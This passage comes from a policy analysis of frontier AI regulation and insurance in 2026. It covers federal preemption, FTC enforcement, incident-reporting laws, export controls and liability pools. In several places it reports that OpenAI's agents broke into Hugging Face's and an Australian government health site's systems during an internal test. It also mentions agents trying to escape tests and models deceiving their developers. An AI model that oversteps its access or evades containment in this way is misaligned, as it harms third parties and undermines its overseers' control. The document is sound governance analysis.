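The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

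Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and to consider withholding broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and this effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026. New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their own AI laws.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would also require more incident reporting and add audits of systems that help build their own successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

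If Congress passed a weak law that overrode stronger state ones, states could not require more than the federal minimum, and Illinois might never begin its audits. Trahan's new approach avoids this, but it does not provide the single set of rules that many developers want most from a federal law.

The bill hasn't passed either house. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate there. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, or every Democrat plus about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

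### Punishing a broken promise

The Accord has no legal force of its own, but a company that breaks it could still get into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that publicly promises outside audits and never has them.

The FTC would first demand documents from the company. If it found that a promise was misleading and mattered to customers, it could bring a complaint, and most companies would settle. The settlement, called a consent order, often lasts 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook paid nothing in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

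So the FTC can turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, and the Facebook fine was far larger than any penalty in the state AI laws. But the fine took almost eight years, long enough for an AI developer to release many generations of models.

The FTC would also have trouble proving its case. It would need to decide what "robust" controls are and show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions, but someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may not care who audits the company's training runs.

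This route also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, or none. A company that promises an audit by a named organisation every six months is easier to sue than one that promises to take safety seriously, and a developer that hasn't signed the Accord can't be sued for breaking it. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's standard practice and judge other companies by it, but someone would first have to sue and win. It also asks whether a good audit would protect a developer from federal action, a question the Accord doesn't settle.

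SB 53 avoids several of these problems. California's Attorney General only has to prove that the developer failed to follow its own framework, not that anyone was deceived. A covered developer can't escape liability by refusing to publish a framework, because that also violates the law.

### Who is safe to report an accident

The incident laws cover less than they seem to. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law firm ZwillGen summarises the term more broadly, as model behaviour that causes, or seriously risks, death, injury or loss of control.

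OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July without injuring anyone, so it's unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report the attack. If it did, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident. The company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the report would have been due around 4 August, three weeks before the detailed public reports. Most near misses, such as an agent trying and failing to escape from a test, fall well outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

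Under *California SB 53*, the reports that the state does receive are exempt from its public-records law, as are developers' confidential assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries each year. The exemption resembles the protection that INPO's reports gained from the *Critical Mass* ruling, and it should reassure companies that worry about competitors and journalists seeing their reports.

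Confidentiality does much less for a company that worries about the Attorney General, because it doesn't stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In the invented example from the start, a firm that skimps on safety expects to lose 3 if it keeps quiet and 30 if it admits it.

A "limited use" rule could fix most of this. The regulator couldn't use the firm's report as evidence in an enforcement case, but it could still punish the firm using evidence from elsewhere. A firm that confessed would then expect to lose about 3, the same as if it had kept quiet. In practice it might lose a bit more, because the regulator would know where to look. Unlike an amnesty, the rule would still give the firm a reason to be careful.

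Australia may become the first country to try this for frontier AI. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics, and the government thought the company had told it too little. On 10 November it announced plans for compulsory protections and a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what frontier developers operating in Australia would have to do:

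- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

In October, a parliamentary committee had advised the government to extend Australia's existing limited-use protections to frontier AI companies that volunteer information. The announcement didn't mention these protections, but the review of the health website incident, published the same day, recommended exploring similar ones for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the review's recommendations.

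Near misses are the most promising part of this, since California's law excludes most of them. The review also recommended considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. That is compatible with protecting reports if the protection excludes deliberate wrongdoing, but a company's lawyers will want to know what counts as deliberate before they let anyone send in a report.

Australia hasn't yet published a draft of its planned law, a start date or the size of the penalties, and it hasn't decided which companies count as frontier developers.

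Employees need protection too, because they often know about problems that management would rather not report. SB 53 bars developers from silencing certain employees who reasonably believe the company is endangering the public, and it lets them sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois has adopted similar protections, but New York hasn't. The California provision covers only employees whose work involves managing serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

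### The argument over timing

Opponents of early regulation worry that governments will write today's poor understanding of AI into law. Developers have been testing models for dangerous abilities for only a few years, and a rule requiring particular tests could force them to keep running those tests long after better ones exist. Companies might also stop looking for dangers that the rule didn't mention. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon become outdated, while a duty to have effective controls and independent testing would probably last longer.

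Offshore oil gives this worry some support, since the 2010 safety management rule relied on a 1993 industry standard. But it is better evidence for the opposing view, because the Deepwater Horizon exploded while the regulator was still putting off a compulsory rule.

Supporters of early regulation also point out that a voluntary body has no authority to appeal to when a member refuses to cooperate. Suppose SAFA told a member that its new model was unsafe and the member released it anyway. SAFA could object publicly or expel the company, but the developer would probably know from the start that neither would take the model off the market.

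Regulators can enforce some basic requirements without a settled science of AI safety. They can check that a company follows its own plan, reports accidents and lets evaluators in. They can also act in obvious cases, as the NRC did when it closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after operators had slept on duty. Governments could therefore pass laws on access, reporting and emergency powers now, and leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them every few months.

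This wouldn't eliminate the risk of bad rules. A vague duty to have "effective" controls gives a regulator wide discretion, which it might use to punish companies it dislikes or excuse those it favors. An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad rule, but it would also give companies a reason to wait for the rule to lapse. The June draft of the federal bill would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

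### Powers a safety body could call on

INPO's verdict on Peach Bottom mattered because the NRC could keep the plant shut. A regulator doing the same job for AI would need the power to stop a model and keep it stopped until the company fixed the problem. It would also need to listen to experts from the industry.

The European Commission comes closest on paper. It can demand information about a model, test it or appoint outside experts to do so, require the company to reduce serious risks, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The Act also includes a panel of independent scientists that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. SAFA isn't that panel, but it is free to send the Commission its concerns. American developers would probably hate this, especially if their government saw it as helping Europe regulate American companies. A company that lost access to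 the EU market could still operate everywhere else.

The strongest power the US government has used over frontier AI comes from export law. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

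Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the government had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them.

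No American law written for AI safety has affected a developer so quickly. What happened to Anthropic probably affected other developers too. OpenAI had just seen it happen and had good reason to cooperate, and it made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its next model.

But export law is a poor substitute for the NRC. Congress wrote it to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, so a model that endangered only Americans might fall outside it. A developer that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving American customers. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. The government had advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department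 Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

The secrecy may be a bigger problem for an industry safety body. At Peach Bottom, everyone knew that the plant was shut, roughly why, and that the owner needed an acceptable recovery plan. The letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restrictions. An industry panel can't usefully judge whether a company has fixed a problem if nobody will say what the problem is. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that orders like this can also become precedents without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule.

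State attorneys general and the FTC are more open because they make their case in public, but slower. They could use a safety body's findings as evidence if the body agreed to share them. Illinois's auditors might provide better evidence from 2028. But a $3 million penalty wouldn't make a large developer hold back a model that earned that much in an hour or two.

The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that most of these powers don't cover training and testing inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a ban on selling the model wouldn't have prevented the attack. The NRC can stop a reactor whether or not its owner is selling electricity. An AI authority with equivalent power would need to be able to suspend training runs and internal tests, and to know when they were happening.

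## Frontier AI: what insurers can and cannot demand

AI developers already buy a good deal of insurance, so insurers might demand safety measures that American law doesn't require. But unlike shipowners and nuclear utilities, which need cover to operate, an AI developer can carry on if it can't insure itself against a catastrophe.

### What developers' policies cover

Frontier developers hold much the same policies as other large technology companies. Trout identifies three that matter for AI. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay when someone sues over a negligent mistake, such as a bug that an AI agent wrote into a program. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and property damage. Some cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security hole. Business customers practically insist that developers carry general liability and cyber insurance.

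Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon says it accounts for more than 90 percent of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous, so insurers may already owe money for many ordinary AI mistakes.

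Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude several kinds of catastrophe, including war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake.

AI developers' insurance cover looks small beside the claims they face. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). Copyright lawsuits alone could cost it billions. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

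Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies fill prospectuses with warnings to guard against lawsuits, but people who sell AI insurance agree with this one. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sells it.

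### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that much of the American market uses. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from the technology, as the law firm Fenwick explains. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images, audio, video or code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), which covers nearly everything a frontier developer sells.

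Some insurers had already written their own exclusions. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

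These filings allow insurers to exclude AI but don't show how many customers have lost cover. Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* reported that AIG said in 2025 it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Insurers may mostly want to be able to stop covering AI quickly if claims rise. Some customers will resist. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

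Insurers worry more about thousands of related claims than about one huge claim. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times, but thousands of them may use the same model. If a fault in that model cost 10,000 customers $1 million each, the insurer would face $10 billion of claims at once.

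### Cover for businesses that use AI

Specialist insurers now fill some of the gaps, mainly by covering businesses that use AI. Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before insuring it and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. It won't cover anything related to medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Munich Re covers companies that build models as well as those that use them, but its $50 million limit is tiny compared with a large developer's possible losses.

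These policies can also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a named model doing a named job, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, that exclusion might apply to every frontier model, since even developers can't fully explain them.

An insurer can ask a bank to have a person approve every payment an AI agent proposes, and the bank can easily do so. The insurer can't usefully ask the bank to change how OpenAI trained the model. But it could refuse to cover businesses unless their AI supplier had passed certain tests, which would give a developer that wanted those businesses as customers a reason to take the tests. Cyber insurers have used this kind of condition to make customers adopt stronger login checks. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions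 in material a model reads.

This would probably work best for faults that developers already want to fix. A developer whose model invents facts loses customers to competitors, so it has a reason to improve the model. According to Trout, preventing a rare catastrophe does not reliably give a developer a competitive advantage. A customer's insurer also has little interest in what a developer does during its own tests, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

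### Who would pay for a runaway agent

After the incidents of summer 2026, cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began to review their policies. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes how an agent that a company lets into its network to repair security holes might exploit one of them and expose private data. Most cyber policies are written with an intruder in mind, but this case would involve no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

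A victim in Hugging Face's position would probably be covered, because a typical cyber policy responds to unauthorised access by either a person or a program, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts. The developer might not be covered, because its own cyber policy wouldn't automatically cover its liability for attacking someone else, and its errors and omissions policy would generally require proof that the company had done something wrong.

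The victim's insurer may therefore be the one that pays for the damage from such an attack, and it has no contract with the developer. It could sue the developer to recover its money, but it couldn't inspect the laboratory beforehand or charge the developer more for careless testing.

Insurers also learned little from the incidents about the likely cost of a serious attack, because none caused reported damage. They still have few claims to learn from, and the models may change substantially before more claims come in.

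### Why developers can refuse

No law appears to require frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe. The European, Californian, New York and Illinois laws mainly require safety plans, testing, audits and reports. The White House Accord calls for an external auditor but not an insurer.

The largest developers can also pay for ordinary accidents themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies can get only about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies, and in 2025 he thought that a sudden bill of that size might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since become much richer. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, although it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Smaller developers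 could still go bankrupt.

So a rich developer can reject an insurer's conditions for ordinary cover, and insurers can't threaten to withdraw catastrophe cover that they don't sell.

Unsettled law makes such cover harder to sell. Courts haven't established when a developer must pay for harm its model causes, especially if someone else misused the model. The 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts may offer less protection to AI companies, because their models help create the content. An insurer must guess how courts will rule before it can set a price, and a developer that expects to win in court has less reason to buy cover.

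A company also can't pay more in a lawsuit than it has. If a developer has $100 billion, a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage costs it no more than one that does $100 billion, so the developer has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

Trout nevertheless came to think that bankruptcy isn't the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident, because they believe they are racing to build something that could decide humanity's future. An insurer has no stake in winning that race, so it might judge a new model more soberly. But if having to set aside $80 billion wouldn't change how developers act, a higher premium won't slow them down much. The insurer would need the power to make a developer stop, which it could get only if the developer needed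 its cover to operate.

One existing kind of policy, directors' and officers' insurance, may have more influence because it protects executives personally from lawsuits over how they ran the company. David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny this cover by citing a safety report that staff had made internally under the Accord. That would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down. Executives would have less reason to discourage reports if insurers denied cover only to those who ignored one.

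### A law to make developers insure

Trout wants governments to require only the few frontier developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The law would also ban developers from insuring themselves through pure captives, because no outsider would then judge their risks.

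He thinks a broader law would achieve less. If every business that built or used AI had to buy $100 million of cover, insurers would compete for many small customers and learn about the risks only as claims came in. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. Google and Microsoft could meet the requirement through their own captive insurers.

The narrow law might require insurance that nobody sells. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year at the 10 percent rate. A large developer could afford that, but if no insurer offered the policy, the law would in effect ban frontier development.

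Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear utilities did with NEIL, and threaten to make commercial insurers pool the risk if developers didn't form one. A mutual would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers, who know far more about AI than insurers do. It could also require its members to join SAFA, as NEIL expects utilities to join INPO. Developers can easily do without SAFA membership now, but this requirement would make it hard to refuse.

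The mutual would have to judge the companies that own it. If they all underestimated the danger, they would charge themselves too little and impose weak conditions. A strong financial rating is supposed to prevent this, but it would do so only if the rating agency understood the risk better than the developers do. A newcomer might also have to buy cover from a company its competitors own. An independent board and a right of appeal would help protect the newcomer.

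### Five developers in a pool

Retrospective premiums could raise more money than ordinary policies. Suppose five developers each have $1 billion of primary cover, and each must pay $4 billion after a catastrophe at any of the five. If one of them causes $50 billion of damage, its primary insurer pays $1 billion and the five developers pay $20 billion between them. These payments cover $21 billion of the damage and leave $29 billion uncovered.

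The effect on safety depends on who bears the $29 billion. Suppose also that the developer that caused the disaster, called the culprit below, could have cut its yearly chance of causing it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, that would have prevented $250 million of damage a year. The table shows how much of this benefit the developers would have received. In every row, the primary insurer pays the first $1 billion.

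| Arrangement | Culprit pays | Each rival pays | Nobody pays | Culprit's yearly gain from halving the risk | Four rivals' combined yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, culprit can pay everything | $49 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $245 million | Nothing |
| No pool, culprit has only $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $39 billion | $50 million | Nothing |
| Pool, culprit can pay everything | $33 billion | $4 billion | Nothing | $165 million | $80 million |
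| Pool, culprit has only $10 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $23 billion | $50 million | $80 million |
| Pool, law caps total liability at $21 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $29 billion | $20 million | $80 million |

Without a pool, a rival's accident hurts the other developers only through any damage to the industry's reputation. A pool would give each developer a 1 percent chance each year of owing $4 billion for an accident at any given rival. With four rivals, that averages $160 million a year, more than INPO's entire yearly budget of about $110 million, so the developers would have good reason to pay for serious inspections of one another.

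The pool helps most when the developer that causes the damage can't pay for it. In the fourth row, that developer's rivals together gain more from its caution than it does. But they can act on this only if they can see what it is doing and make it change, so the pool would need inspectors and some power over its members. Otherwise, the developers would only share the cost of the damage.

A rich developer would have less reason to be careful if its rivals shared the cost. Its gain from halving the risk would fall from $245 million to $165 million, and to $20 million if the law also capped liability. Under the cap, all five developers together would gain only $100 million from a precaution that prevents $250 million of damage.

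Real developers might also care little about paying $4 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the payment would equal about three weeks of revenue. A weaker company might not be able to pay, particularly if the disaster frightened investors away from the whole industry. The pool could require members to set aside some of the money in advance, but that would cost them more.

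### The price of a liability cap

The nuclear industry accepted retrospective premiums as part of a law that also capped its liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar bargain for AI. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes even if they hadn't been negligent, and victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies to sue. In return, the law would limit what developers owed.

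A liability cap makes the risk easier to insure, since the insurer knows the most it could lose. But someone still bears the damage above the cap, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out in discussing nuclear power. In the invented example, each developer exposes the public to a 1 percent chance each year of a $29 billion loss. Each developer therefore receives a benefit worth $290 million a year without paying for it.

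Some people in the industry want the government to act as a backstop, which would raise the same problem. If the government promised to pay for the worst disasters without charging developers, it would subsidise the most dangerous work. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a premium that reflects the risk and spend the money on safety. This would work like a tax on dangerous development, and the government would have to estimate the danger to set the rate.

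### Punitive damages for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for them to pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose a developer's careless testing creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster. The average damage is $1 billion a year, but no company could pay $10 trillion after a disaster. If the same carelessness also creates a 10 percent chance each year of a small accident, punitive damages of $10 billion per small accident would cost the developer an average of $1 billion a year, which it could avoid by testing more carefully.

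Insurers wouldn't necessarily pay these punitive damages. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard exclusion for them that an insurer can attach to a general liability policy. The exclusion would serve Weil's purpose, because the developer would bear the full cost of the damages.

Punitive awards this large would be very hard to justify in court. A judge or jury would have to decide how close a small accident had come to a disaster that nobody had seen. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the victim had lost $10 million, the award in this example would be 1,000 times the compensation. Courts have sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, but they would have to extend that reasoning much further to uphold such an award.

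Weil's proposal could also make developers less candid. Safety bodies want their members to report near misses, but a developer that explained how narrowly it had avoided a disaster might be providing evidence for a $10 billion penalty. The victim would usually know about the accident, so the developer couldn't hide it completely, but it could play down the danger. A limited-use rule for safety reports would reduce this problem if it covered private lawsuits as well as regulators' cases.

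### Do insurers know enough?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work on cyber insurance Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Most of the people with the necessary knowledge work for the developers.

Trout replies that insurers could still set premiums by crude measures, such as the size of a developer's operations and the industries that use its models. If wider use meant a higher premium, a developer might release models more slowly or keep them out of dangerous work. That could be useful, but such premiums wouldn't reward the developer for better safeguards. Shipping's reinsurance charges have the same weakness, since they depend on a ship's type rather than the condition of its tanks.

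Insurers have done reasonably well with rare disasters they could imagine, such as nuclear accidents. They did much worse with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and businesses' losses in the Covid lockdowns, which they hadn't expected. After the 2001 attacks, many stopped offering affordable terrorism cover until the government stepped in. An AI insurer could model a cyberattack on a power grid, but it might overlook a kind of failure that only a more capable model could cause. Trout proposes requiring insurers to search systematically for such dangers, perhaps with the government's help.

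No insurance can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. Some probably would, such as better control over what AI agents can access during tests. But an insurer would have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that helped only against extinction, or against damage far above its policy limit.

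Trout also acknowledges that successful private regulation could stop governments from developing their own expertise. A mutual could hire many of the few people who know how to examine a frontier model, and the state would then find it harder to check the mutual's work.
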